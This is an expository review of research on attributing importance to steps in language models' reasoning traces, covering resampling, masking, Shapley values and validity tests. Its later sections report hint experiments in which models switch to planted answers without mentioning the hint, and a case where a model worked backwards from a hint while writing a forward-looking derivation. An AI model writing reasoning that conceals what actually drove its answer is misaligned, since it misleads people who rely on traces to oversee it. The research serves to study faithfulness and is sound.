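This is the difference between 90 percent with the plan and 50 percent with something else. It resembles counterfactual importance, but for a single answer. The researchers didn't use the corrected version in their experiments, because it requires deciding which steps count as the same.

A logically necessary step can have zero advantage, for much the same reason that replacing a calculation often changes little. The paper's example is a model that evaluates a logical expression and can reach the correct result from any point in its trace.

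### Finding consequential steps

The researchers took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters answer each one ten times. They generated 50 rollouts from every step. Most runs had the models' thinking mode off, so the responses contain step-by-step working but not the very long traces typical of reasoning models. They also tested the smallest model with thinking mode on, for three benchmarks. In all these experiments, a step is a paragraph, so it can include both a plan and the calculation that follows.

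Fifty rollouts per step are too few to judge individual steps. If the probability of the original answer rises from 0.5 to 0.7 at some step, the estimated difference between two sets of 50 rollouts has a standard error of about 0.10. Detecting a change of 0.1 reliably would take about 392 rollouts per step.

The researchers therefore used changepoint detection, which divides the trace into stretches where the chance of the original answer stays constant. It adds a boundary only when this improves the fit by more than a fixed penalty. With 25 steps on each side of a boundary, the comparison uses 1,250 rollouts per side, which reduces the standard error in the example to about 0.02. The researchers call a step consequential if there is at least a 95 percent probability that the change at its boundary exceeds 0.1 and the data place the boundary at that exact step.

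They tested this by splitting the rollouts in half. Of the steps the procedure selected using one half, 97 to 99 percent met its size criterion in the other. The figure was only 10 to 36 percent for a standard test of each step separately.

Consequential steps are rare. In the smallest model with thinking mode off, they make up 1.8 percent of steps on the five benchmarks used for training and 2.3 percent on the sixth. With thinking mode on, the figure is about 0.5 percent. One reason is that the answer is often nearly settled before the first step. In 61 percent of the smallest model's responses with thinking mode on, the chance of reaching the correct answer was above 50 percent at every point in the trace, compared with 24 percent of responses with it off.

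The definition also makes such steps rarer. Of the 17,310 boundaries that the procedure found, only 7,563 passed both requirements. The rest were too small or too hard to place. The procedure can also mistake an influence that builds up gradually for the effect of a single step. It did so in 81 percent of simulated cases where the probability rose steadily over five steps. The researchers found signs of such gradual changes in 4 to 13 percent of real traces, most often with thinking mode on.

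With thinking mode off, expressions of doubt and self-checks were most often consequential in correct responses. In Bogdan and colleagues' traces, by contrast, self-checking sentences had low counterfactual importance. Step size could explain some of the difference, because a paragraph that starts with a check may also correct the error it finds, and the effect is attributed to the whole paragraph.

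### Predicting importance from the text

Two steps in one geometry trace illustrate why a step's importance is hard to judge from its text. One suggests that the model may have made an error in the problem setup, and the other that its error may be in the coordinates of point A. The first had no effect on the chance of the final answer, while the second led the model to a sign error and raised that chance from about 52 to 94 percent.

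To see how well a reader could identify consequential steps in general, the researchers gave four Qwen models the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step, and asked them to estimate the step's advantage. They also trained versions of the same models, called critics, on the measured effects from five of the benchmarks. They scored both the original models and the critics by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of selected steps that are consequential, and recall is the share of consequential steps that are selected. A perfect ranking scores 1, but a random one scores about 0.02 because few steps are consequential.

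Even a perfect reader would score below 1, since the labels come from a limited number of rollouts. The researchers estimated this noise ceiling by using the advantage estimates from half of the rollouts to predict the labels from the other half. For the smallest model with thinking mode off, on held-out data from the training benchmarks, they found:

| Predictor | Responses | Score | Estimated ceiling |
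|---|---|---|---|
| Best untrained judge | All | 0.065 | About 0.6 |
| Trained critics | Incorrect | 0.28 to 0.30 | About 0.6 |
| Trained critics | Correct | 0.065 to 0.10 | 0.51 to 0.64 |

The true ceiling may well be higher, because the half-sample estimates used as the predictor are noisy too. Measurement error therefore can't explain why the untrained judges did so badly. They did even worse when the researchers asked them for the probability of the answer before and after each step and took the difference. Every judge then did about as well as a random ranking.

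Training helped mainly with incorrect responses. Among the 0.5 percent of steps that the best critics ranked highest, 55 to 60 percent of those in incorrect responses were consequential, close to the ceiling of about 61 percent. In correct responses, 8 to 16 percent were consequential, against a ceiling of 72 percent. Incorrect responses may be easier because the model often settles on its wrong answer in the step that states it, and a critic can learn to pick that step.

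The low scores on correct responses suggest that the text contains limited clues to which steps mattered, though a better-trained critic might find more of them. These scores conflict less than they appear to with the 80 percent accuracy of Nikankin and colleagues' probes. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 80 percent of important steps and 80 percent of unimportant ones. If half of all steps are important, 80 percent of the steps it selects will be important. If only 2 percent are, that figure falls to about 8 percent. The two papers also define importance differently, so a probe that predicts which steps belong to the core might be no better than a critic at predicting advantage.

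### How the tests could rank methods differently

The tests reward different things, mainly because they treat the text after a step differently:

| Test | What happens to the later text | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation curve | It stays the same | Finding the units that later wording depends on |
| Sufficient subset | It stays, apart from other deleted steps | Keeping the fewest steps from which the model can answer at once |
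| Advantage | The model writes it afresh | Finding the steps that change the chance of the final answer |

In the base-16 trace, sentence 13 proposes converting the number to decimal, and sentence 32 gives the result. A method that ranks sentence 13 first would probably do well when tested against advantage, because choosing decimal raised the chance of a correct answer. It would do less well on the subset test, because the model can answer from sentence 32 without sentence 13.

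A method that prefers sentence 32 would probably show the reverse pattern. Once the model has decided to convert the number, it is very likely to reach 419,430, so the sentence that states this result has little advantage. But the model needs that number, or a restatement of it, to answer immediately. Sentence 46 could score well on a perturbation curve, because deleting it might make the recheck that follows less likely. It would add nothing in the subset test and probably have little advantage, since the check only confirmed the earlier result.

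So a method could rank first on one test and last on another even if both tests are sound. Advantage is the most relevant reference for a reader who wants to know which steps decided the answer, and it avoids the gaps that deletion leaves in the text. A perturbation curve is better for checking a map of which earlier steps each later step draws on, provided the map doesn't come from the same deletions.

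Language models that judge importance by reading the trace are the only kind of method that appears in all three comparisons, and they do poorly in each. Their judgments give smaller areas than AttriCoT and KL divergence for every model and dataset, lead to larger cores than random order, and fall far short of the noise ceiling for advantage. These results are consistent even though the judges and prompts differ, but some of the comparisons are unfair to the language models. None of the three papers tests receiver-head scores, so there is still no direct evidence of how well attention to a sentence predicts any of these outcomes.

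## How much agreement an explanation needs

The correlation between two attribution methods cannot by itself show whether an explanation is right or wrong. Two methods can agree on every sentence because they share an error, such as missing the same decisive step or favoring early sentences. They can also disagree about most sentences and both be correct, if they measure different things.

### What each method measures

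Wei and colleagues distinguish three levels at which one step of a trace can affect another. A researcher can ask how the model's internal vectors for one step alter its vectors for a later one, how a step changes the range of traces the model might write, or how a step affects the words of one finished trace. The methods described so far are spread across these levels:

| Method | Quantity | What a high score means |
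|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head score | Information read | Certain heads put a lot of weight on the sentence while processing later text |
| Counterfactual importance | Total effect on answers | The model reaches different answers if it writes something else and continues from there |
| Attention suppression | Effect within a fixed text | The model's predictions for the existing later text change when it can't read the sentence |
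| AttriCoT and gradients | Local sensitivity | The words the model actually wrote become less likely when the step is missing or slightly weaker |

Attention suppression and AttriCoT both remove one earlier sentence and keep the later text, so a correlation of 0.5 between them would be disappointing. The same correlation between receiver-head scores and counterfactual importance would be surprisingly high, because heads can attend closely to a checking step that never changes the answer. Both correlations would fall below a threshold of 0.6, but only the first would suggest that something had gone wrong.

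### When either of two steps is enough

Suppose that a trace contains two steps, A and B, and that either is enough for the model to answer correctly:

| Steps present | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A and B | 95% |
| A only | 95% |
| B only | 95% |
| Neither | 10% |

Deleting either A or B alone changes nothing, but deleting both causes a drop of 85 percentage points. As with the repeated 419,430 in the masking example, AttriCoT's single deletions and attention suppression would both rate A as unimportant because B is still there.

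Resampling has a similar problem if A comes first and the model usually writes B even without A. If it does so in 90 percent of the rollouts without A, the success rate in those rollouts is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 10 = 86.5 percent, a drop of only 8.5 points. Resampling gives B no credit, because A is already in the text when the model writes something else in B's place.

Forced answers give a different result. They are correct 10 percent of the time before A and 95 percent after it, so A gets credit for the full 85-point increase and B gets none. If B came first, B would get all the credit. Receiver-head scores could be high for A, B or both, depending on which steps the heads attend to.

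Deletion, suppression and resampling could therefore agree that A hardly matters, and their results could also correlate strongly over the rest of the trace. Someone who went with the majority would dismiss forced answering, the only causal method here that gives A much credit. The agreement is misleading because all three methods remove one step at a time. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses don't yet fully handle such "independent sufficient causes".

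Redundancy seems to be common in real traces. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, deleted single steps from correct traces by four reasoning models. Deleting a step changed the answer in 80 of 8,507 cases on MATH-500 (0.9 percent) and 125 of 3,042 on GSM8K (4.1 percent). These figures probably overstate how much of the reasoning is redundant, because the end of a trace often reveals the answer. For QwQ-32B, one of the models, the last 5 percent of the trace was always enough to recover the answer.

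The question alone can also be nearly enough for a model to answer correctly. When Zhai and colleagues made models answer after their first step, at least half of the correct traces still led to the right answer in six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. For those traces, A and B may both be unnecessary.

When so few steps pass a test, raw agreement means very little. Two methods that each marked a random 0.9 percent of steps as decisive would agree on about 98 percent of steps, almost all of them steps that neither method marked.

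### Shapley values

Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, are a standard way to divide credit among contributors whose effects overlap. To calculate them, add the steps one at a time in every possible order, record how much the result improves when a given step joins, and average the improvements. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) gives the formula for a set of n contributors:

Shapley value of i = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S with i) − v(S))

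Here v(S) is the result when only the members of S are present, and |S| is their number. For two steps there are only two orders. If A joins first, it raises the success rate from 10 to 95 percent, and if it joins second, it adds nothing:

Shapley value of A = ½ × 85 + ½ × 0 = 42.5

B also gets 42.5, so the two values add up to the full 85 points. This looks like a better description of the example than two zeros, but it hides something that the zeros reveal. Compare the redundant case with one where A and B contribute separately, and one where the model needs both:

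| | Either is enough | Each adds half | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with neither | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Success with one | 95% | 52.5% | 10% |
| Success with both | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Loss from deleting A alone | 0 | 42.5 | 85 |
| Shapley value of A | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 |

The Shapley value is the same in all three cases, so it can't show whether the model could do without A, but the loss from deleting A alone differs between them. When that loss is far below the Shapley value, another step can probably take A's place. Accepting only results on which the two methods agree would discard this information.

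Two papers on systems of several AI models take opposite views of such cases. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) examines whether a model is replaceable, and criticizes Shapley values because they give a fully redundant model half the credit. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines how much each agent contributed to a joint result, and criticizes single deletions because they give no credit to an agent with an identical copy. Each view is right for its own question, so anyone asking which steps "mattered" in a trace needs to choose between the two meanings before comparing methods.

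Exact Shapley values also take far too much computation for a long trace, because a trace of 144 sentences has about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets. *SalaMAnder* (2025), which applies Shapley values to chains of thought, reduces the computation by scoring mathematical expressions instead of words and by sampling subsets.

Shapley values also don't account for where a step came from. In the base-16 trace, sentence 33 repeats the number calculated in sentence 32. If later text could use either copy, the two sentences would get equal credit, even though the model wrote sentence 33 because of sentence 32. A researcher could let the model rewrite the text after each missing step, but then v(S) would measure a different quantity. Shapley values therefore don't determine whether the later text should stay fixed.

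### When methods agree for the wrong reason

Two methods can also agree because something else affects both sets of scores. Position is the obvious candidate. Suppose the scores correlate at 0.60, and each correlates at 0.70 with how early a sentence comes. The partial correlation estimates what remains once position is taken into account:

partial correlation = (r − r₁ × r₂) / √((1 − r₁²) × (1 − r₂²))

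Here r is the correlation between the methods, and r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with position. In the example, the partial correlation is (0.60 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.22, so most of the apparent agreement was about which sentences come early.

Position can also hide agreement. If one method's scores correlate at 0.50 with how early a sentence appears and the other's at −0.50, controlling for position would raise an observed correlation of 0.05 between the methods to 0.40. This correction removes only a steady trend, so if a method gives high scores to both ends of a trace, it would be better to compare sentences at similar positions.

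Sentence length could have the same effect. A long sentence usually contains more information than a short one, so deleting or masking it tends to change more of the later text. Two methods that delete or mask sentences might therefore agree mainly about which sentences are long. When the methods score pairs of sentences, the distance between the two sentences also influences both sets of scores.

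An early plan may have more influence because more of the trace comes after it, so correcting for position can remove part of a real effect. Whether to correct depends on the claim. Position is a rival explanation that needs to be ruled out if the claim is that plans matter more than calculations because of what they do, but it doesn't matter if the claim is only that changing sentence 13 would change the answer.

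### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they tried to validate tests of personality and ability. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that two measures of the same trait must agree with each other (convergent validity) and must agree more than measures of different traits do (discriminant validity).

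A 1934 study measured schoolchildren's traits using ratings by other pupils and a word-association test. The pupils' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy on the word-association test. The ratings agreed with one another mostly because they all came from the same method.

To detect this, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and correlates every pair of measures. Campbell and Fiske set four criteria for the results:

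1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate significantly, and strongly enough to justify further study.
2. They should correlate more strongly than measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. They should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of relationships whichever methods are used.

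None of these criteria sets a fixed threshold. Even the requirement for a strong correlation does not include a minimum value, and the other criteria compare results within the same table.

AI researchers have since used the approach. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) used the matrix to check measures of explanation quality. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapted the matrix to 56 benchmarks by checking whether those assigned to the same concept rank models similarly.

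For reasoning traces, the traits could be the total effect and the direct effect of a sentence. The methods could be two ways of removing its content, either replacing it with a sentence of different meaning or masking it from later tokens. Each method can measure both effects, depending on whether the model rewrites the later text. Here are two sets of invented correlations:

| Measures compared | What they share | Scores mainly reflect the effect | Scores mainly reflect the method |
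|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect by replacing and by masking | Effect | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Direct effect by replacing and by masking | Effect | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Total and direct effect, both by replacing | Method | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Total and direct effect, both by masking | Method | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Total effect by replacing, direct effect by masking | Neither | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total effect by masking, direct effect by replacing | Neither | 0.20 | 0.20 |

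The published correlation of 0.20 between resampling and attention suppression belongs in the fifth row. Campbell and Fiske treat this kind of correlation as a baseline for judging the others. Because it is the same in both columns of the example, it is weak evidence either way about whether the two methods are valid. Measuring total effects by masking and direct effects by replacing would be much more informative.

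This application is an inference from their paper, and the analogy is imperfect. A direct effect is part of a total effect, so the two should correlate to some extent even if every measurement is excellent. If most sentences in a trace acted directly, the correlation could be very strong, and the third criterion might not be met even if the methods were sound.

Campbell and Fiske also describe independence between methods as a matter of degree. Agreement between very similar methods is closer to reliability, and agreement is better evidence of validity when the methods are very different. By this standard, agreement between masking a sentence and deleting it should be weak evidence of validity, since the two are nearly equivalent. A strong correlation between masking and resampling would be stronger evidence.

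### Six possible requirements

The cases above suggest six things to ask for in place of a threshold:

| Requirement | Reason | Weakness | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The methods estimate the same quantity | Otherwise they can disagree and both be right | Few existing pairs of methods qualify | Published |
| Agreement is high relative to the methods' reliability | Noise limits how closely two methods can agree | Scores can be repeatable and still wrong | Published |
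| Agreement exceeds what position, length and distance would produce | These can make unrelated scores look alike | The correction can remove real effects | Mostly inferred |
| The methods agree on the top-ranked steps | A reader usually looks at only a few steps | The length of the list is arbitrary | Partly inferred |
| The scores predict the results of new interventions | An attribution should say what would happen if a step changed | Success with one intervention may not carry over to another | Published |
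| The methods recover known dependencies | The right answer is available for comparison | Artificial cases may be easier than real reasoning | Partly inferred |

The requirements about a shared quantity and reliability come from Campbell and Fiske, who put each measure's reliability in the same table as its correlations. When methods aren't fully independent, they look for agreement about a specific trait beyond the agreement that the shared method produces. Using position, length and distance as baselines for sentence scores is an inference from that precedent.

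Random error limits how strongly two noisy methods can correlate, so a correlation of 0.5 between them could be close to the highest possible. If both methods had reliabilities near 1, the same correlation would leave a lot of disagreement that random error couldn't explain.

Krishna and colleagues provided measures of agreement on the top-ranked features, but they didn't propose a threshold for how much agreement is enough for reasoning traces. Redundancy makes a threshold hard to set. Suppose two methods' top-five lists share four sentences, and the fifth is sentence A in one list and sentence B in the other. The overlap is 4 of 5, but if A and B are interchangeable, both methods found the same information. Counting interchangeable sentences as one item would fix this, but someone would first have to work out which sentences are interchangeable.

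### Predicting a new intervention

A prediction test is more demanding than a correlation because both methods can fail it. In the redundant case, the single-deletion scores are both 0, which implies that deleting both steps would leave the success rate at 95 percent, but the rate actually falls to 10 percent. The Shapley values are both 42.5. They correctly predict the loss from deleting both steps, but they also imply that deleting A alone would lower the rate to 52.5 percent, when it actually stays at 95 percent.

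The statement "either A or B is enough" predicts all four results, but no pair of additive scores can. When steps interact, an explanation therefore has to describe the interaction, because closer agreement on individual scores doesn't provide that information.

*SkillShapley* (2026) compares rankings in this way, though for AI agents and not for reasoning traces. It ranks the steps in written skills that tell an agent how to carry out a task. On all three tasks where exact Shapley values were feasible, deleting steps in order of those values reduced performance faster than using rankings from single deletions, from each step alone or from random order. This supports using Shapley values to predict the effect of removing several steps together. But Shapley values are also calculated from deletions, so the test favors them somewhat, much as perturbation curves favor AttriCoT.

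A stricter test would use one intervention to produce the scores and another to check them. For example, a researcher could score sentences by masking, predict which ones would change the answer if the model replaced them and continued, and then run the rollouts. Passing would show that the method captures something beyond the effect of masking, but a method that failed might still describe direct effects correctly. This test therefore also requires both interventions to measure the same quantity.

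### Cases with known dependencies

All these checks compare one estimate with another or with a noisy measurement. When the true dependency is known, researchers can compare an attribution with it.

The closest precedents come from research on circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. *EXP-CAM* (2025) reports that ACDC, an automated method by Conmy and colleagues, rediscovered known circuits in transformers, the type of network behind language models. That is encouraging, but a circuit that earlier researchers found by studying a trained model is only as certain as their analysis. If ACDC and the earlier researchers used similar interventions, their results could share the same errors.

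A dependency is more certain if the researcher builds it in. One could put a random six-digit code in a single sentence of a trace and have the model use the code later. The model has only a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it, so a correct answer must depend on that sentence. The three cases in the Shapley table suggest variations:

| Where the code appears | What a good method should find |
|---|---|
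| In one sentence | The model needs that sentence |
| In full in two sentences | Either sentence is enough |
| Half in each of two sentences | The model needs both |
| In one sentence, and doubled in a later one | The later result depends on the earlier number |

Such a test would quickly show which methods miss redundancy. But copying a code is much simpler than choosing a strategy, so a method could pass every row and still fail to detect the importance of a plan like sentence 13. The inserted text might also be something the model would never write itself. Passing the test would therefore be modest evidence for a method, although failing it would be strong evidence against the method for the dependency being tested.

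A task with a known correct procedure can show which information the answer needs, but not which of several procedures the model followed. The model in the base-16 trace, for example, could have counted the bits of the first digit without converting the number to decimal.

### Causal abstraction and rival explanations

Causal abstraction sets a stricter standard for claims about procedures. The explanation is a small causal model whose variables correspond to parts of the full system. An intervention on a variable in the small model has to produce the same result as the matching intervention on the full system. In the small model for the redundant steps, the answer would usually be correct if A or B is present, and the researcher would check all four combinations of A and B being present or absent.

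The standard also covers what the explanation leaves out. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, point out that causal abstraction requires a causal justification for excluding any component. Applied to the text of a 144-sentence trace, this would mean showing that the omitted sentences don't matter, alone or together. If the explanation uses six sentences, a researcher can test all 64 combinations of them. The other 138 sentences have too many combinations to test, so a researcher could only sample from those.

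Méloux and colleagues studied whether existing tests of mechanistic explanations rule out all but one explanation. They trained very small neural networks on logical functions so they could list all or nearly all of the candidate explanations. One function was XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute it as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". These give the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

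One study searched one XOR network in two ways. The first search found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's behavior perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 valid interpretations as a sequence of logical operations, for a total of 45,543.

They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could correspond to each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and compared the outputs. They found 159 matches with perfect scores, including at least one for each algorithm.

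As the hidden layers widened from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity.

These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may not have the same problem. They reasonably add that anyone who expects it to disappear should explain why. They suggest that ideas from causal abstraction could help narrow the candidate explanations, but their experiments don't show that these ideas would leave only one.

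How closely sentence attribution methods must agree depends on the claim. Once a researcher specifies what replaces sentence 13 and whether the later text stays fixed, the effect on the answer has one true value. Two sound methods for estimating it should converge as the number of samples grows, and if they don't, at least one has a systematic error. But several accounts of how the model used sentence 13 might fit every test so far.

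Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation is acceptable if it predicts the model's behavior and shows how to change it, even if a rival does so equally well. This seems right for someone who wants to know which sentence to edit, but it is less satisfying for someone who wants to know which procedure the model followed. In the XOR network, two methods could have agreed on one circuit even though 84 others fit the behavior just as well.

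## From a map of influence to a faithful account of reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which an intermediate value of 0.8 led to 4. Analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

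A map of influence between sentences could correctly include an arrow from the sentence with 0.8 to the sentence with 4. But anyone who took the map as an explanation would think the model got 4 by calculating 0.8, when the hint led the model to both numbers.

### Faithful attributions and faithful texts

The attribution in this example could be faithful even though the text isn't. To check an attribution, a researcher changes sentences in the trace and sees whether the scores predict the effects. This test can't show whether the text is faithful, because the scores cover only sentences that are in the trace, not ones that are missing. To check the text, the researcher has to change something outside the trace, such as the question, or examine the model's internal activity.

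Conversely, a trace could include every consideration that mattered, while an attribution method ranks its sentences wrongly because of their position.

Wei and colleagues draw much the same distinction, and suggest that the causal structure within a trace can help show where its text becomes unfaithful. This seems right if the map also covers the question, because the decisive arrow in the trigonometry example starts at the hint.

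### Effects that don't come from a sentence's meaning

Deleting a sentence removes its meaning, its exact words, and the computation the model does at its tokens. Losing any of these could produce the effect an attribution method measures.

The extra computation can help by itself. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Pfau and colleagues in which adding meaningless filler such as "..." let models solve problems they had previously failed. The filler worked particularly well when training included dense supervision. Goyal and colleagues improved performance on several tasks by adding learned "pause" tokens. Other researchers found that models trained on random or corrupted traces can do about as well as those trained on correct ones.

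These results largely depend on special training, so they don't show that ordinary reasoning models use their sentences as filler. But they do show that text can help a model without meaning anything. Three kinds of replacement would help separate the possibilities:

| Replacement for the sentence | What stays roughly the same | What the sentence's effect depended on, if it disappears |
|---|---|---|
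| A paraphrase | Meaning and length | Exact wording |
| Filler of the same length | Number of tokens | Meaning or wording |
| The same sentence with a different number | Wording and length | The number |

Counterfactual importance doesn't separate them, because a replacement with a different meaning also has different words and usually a different length.

### Considerations without a sentence

A consideration that the model never writes down does not appear on a map of the trace. Whether a researcher can add it depends on its source.

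A hint in the question is the easiest influence to test. Wei and colleagues' method scores the sentences of the question as well as the steps of the trace, so it could delete "A professor thinks the answer is B" and find which later steps become less likely. A pattern spread over the prompt is harder to test this way. If a prompt contains five worked examples whose correct option is always A, deleting one example leaves the pattern in the other four.

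A preference the model acquired in training isn't in the text, so there is nothing to delete. In their résumé study, Macar and colleagues could measure the effect of gender and ethnicity by changing the candidate's name, but they first had to suspect that names mattered.

### The hint experiments

To test whether a trace omits considerations that influenced the answer, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint, keep the cases where the hint changes the answer, and check whether the trace mentions the hint.

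Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on a suite of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the ordering, and when it led the models to a wrong answer, they still argued for that answer in detail.

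In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models by putting an answer directly in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Barez and colleagues say the models "almost never" admit the influence, which is too strong for 39 percent.

Also in 2025, Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3. This suggests that training a model to reason makes it mention hints more often. But DeepSeek-R1's rate depends heavily on the test, at 39 percent in one and 59 percent in the other, so neither figure is a general measure of how faithful the model's traces are.

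Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test on three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three sets of multiple-choice questions that require several steps of reasoning. Each hint pointed to a randomly chosen answer other than the model's own. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the prompt's metadata, or black squares marking an option. The models always generated their most likely next token, so random sampling couldn't explain a change of answer.

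In every combination of model, dataset and hint, at least 80 percent of the traces where the model switched to the hinted answer did not mention the hint. For the metadata and black-square hints, nearly all of these traces omitted it. Zaman and Srivastava also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. The omission rate was still high, but fell to as low as 65 percent on one dataset.

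Another language model labeled whether each trace mentioned the hint. Only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 percent of the real ones. The labels for individual traces are therefore unreliable, but the overall rate may be about right because false and missed mentions roughly cancel. If the model reports mentions in 20 of 100 traces, about 7 are real, which implies about 23 real mentions overall.

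### Step advantage in the same setting

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* compares hint tests with step advantage, which is how much a step changes the chance of the original answer. It uses 100 online posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong, chosen because readers strongly agreed that they were. Qwen3-1.7B, in thinking mode, judged each post once as written and once with an added sentence saying that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong. The researchers then looked for consequential steps with the same procedure as in mathematics.

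| | Without the expert's opinion | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that agree with the expert | 37% | 95% |
| Responses with at least one consequential step | 58% | 15% |
| Steps that are consequential | 5.0% | 1.4% |

The number of consequential steps also fell on the 37 posts where the model's answer already matched the expert's opinion without the hint. So the hint made the answer more certain from the start even when the answer stayed the same. On the five posts where the model didn't follow the hint, the responses looked similar with and without it, although five cases are too few to show much.

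The two tests give different results for one trace that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* prints in full. Near the end, the trace cites the expert's view that the author is not in the wrong and concludes that the answer would be B. A hint test would count this trace as faithful, because the model followed the hint and mentioned it. But the chance of B was close to 100 percent throughout, so no step was consequential, including the one that cites the expert.

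The tests could also disagree in the other direction, as this table shows:

| | At least one consequential step | No consequential step |
|---|---|---|
| The trace mentions the hint | The text includes the hint, and some of the reasoning affected the answer | The text includes the hint, but no step clearly affected the answer |
| The trace doesn't mention the hint | The text omits the hint, but some of the reasoning affected the answer | The text omits the hint, and no step clearly affected the answer |

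The printed trace belongs in the top right. It shows that the tests can give different results, but not how often they do. The results are compatible because a hint test checks whether the text mentions a known influence, while advantage measures whether particular steps made the answer more or less likely.

### What the scores would reveal about a hint

Low advantage doesn't mean that the sentences have no influence in general. If the hint has already raised the chance of an answer to 97 percent, no later sentence can raise it by another 10 points. The same sentences might matter a great deal without the hint. Take an invented trace of 20 sentences, written with a hint in the question:

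| Part of the trace kept | Chance of the hinted answer, hint in the question | Chance of the hinted answer, hint removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 20% |
| First 5 sentences | 97% | 33% |
| First 10 sentences | 98% | 48% |
| First 15 sentences | 98% | 64% |
| All 20 sentences | 99% | 80% |

The average sentence adds 0.1 points when the question contains the hint and 3 points when the hint is removed. Without the hint, the whole trace adds 60 points. The second column of percentages is modeled on Macar and colleagues' experiment, which placed hinted traces in prompts without the hint.

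An ordinary attribution leaves the question unchanged, so it would produce scores near zero for this trace. Those scores would be correct and a useful sign that something other than the trace determined the answer. But they wouldn't identify the hint or show that it had biased what the model wrote. To find that out, a researcher would have to remove the hint and compare the results.

Even then, Macar and colleagues point out that it may be difficult to find a single "lie" in such a trace. They see it as biased but genuine reasoning, partly because hints fail to change the model's answer more than 80 percent of the time.

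### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought isn't enough to explain an answer without further checks. They start from a demanding definition. A trace is a faithful explanation only if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. They break this down into four requirements:

- The stated steps affect the conclusion.
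- The conclusion depends on the stated reasoning and not on some other factor.
- The trace leaves out nothing critical.
- The reasoning is sound.

They then argue that traces often fail these requirements and will probably continue to, because a model computes along many routes at once while its text follows only one. Their example is a model that solved 36 + 59 partly by recalling sums of similar numbers, but described carrying digits when asked how it got the answer. This is weaker evidence than the hint experiments, because the model gave its description after answering and didn't use it to reach the answer.

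Barez and colleagues call the four requirements jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness isn't strictly required, since a model can reason incorrectly. The second statement is better, because if a model multiplies two numbers wrongly and uses the result, a faithful trace should contain the wrong multiplication.

Their test for the first requirement is also too strict. They treat a step as irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. If either of two steps is enough to produce the answer, both would fail this test, even though the model needs one of them.

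Barez and colleagues' practical concern doesn't depend on these details. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and found that 21.7 percent relied on traces as accounts of what the model computed, including 14 of 35 papers on medicine. GPT-4o saw only excerpts, so the percentage is approximate. They still recommend traces for communication and monitoring, but with separate evidence of faithfulness whenever someone uses one as an explanation.

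#### Omission and misdescription

Zaman and Srivastava reply that a hint test counts an incomplete trace as unfaithful. A text has to compress a large parallel computation, so it will always leave things out, but what remains may still describe part of the reasoning correctly. They claim only that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove a trace unfaithful, not that all traces are faithful.

They give three kinds of evidence. First, they replaced entire traces that hadn't mentioned the hint with an ellipsis. This changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in up to 72 percent for the larger models. In those cases, the trace had affected the answer even though it left out the hint.

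Second, they sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 0.9 for one model at k = 16. With the other two hints, it hardly rose in the smaller models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many omissions come from compression, because the model mentions the hint if it has enough attempts.

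This evidence is weak, because the chance rises with k whatever the reason for the omissions. If each trace has a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is:

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

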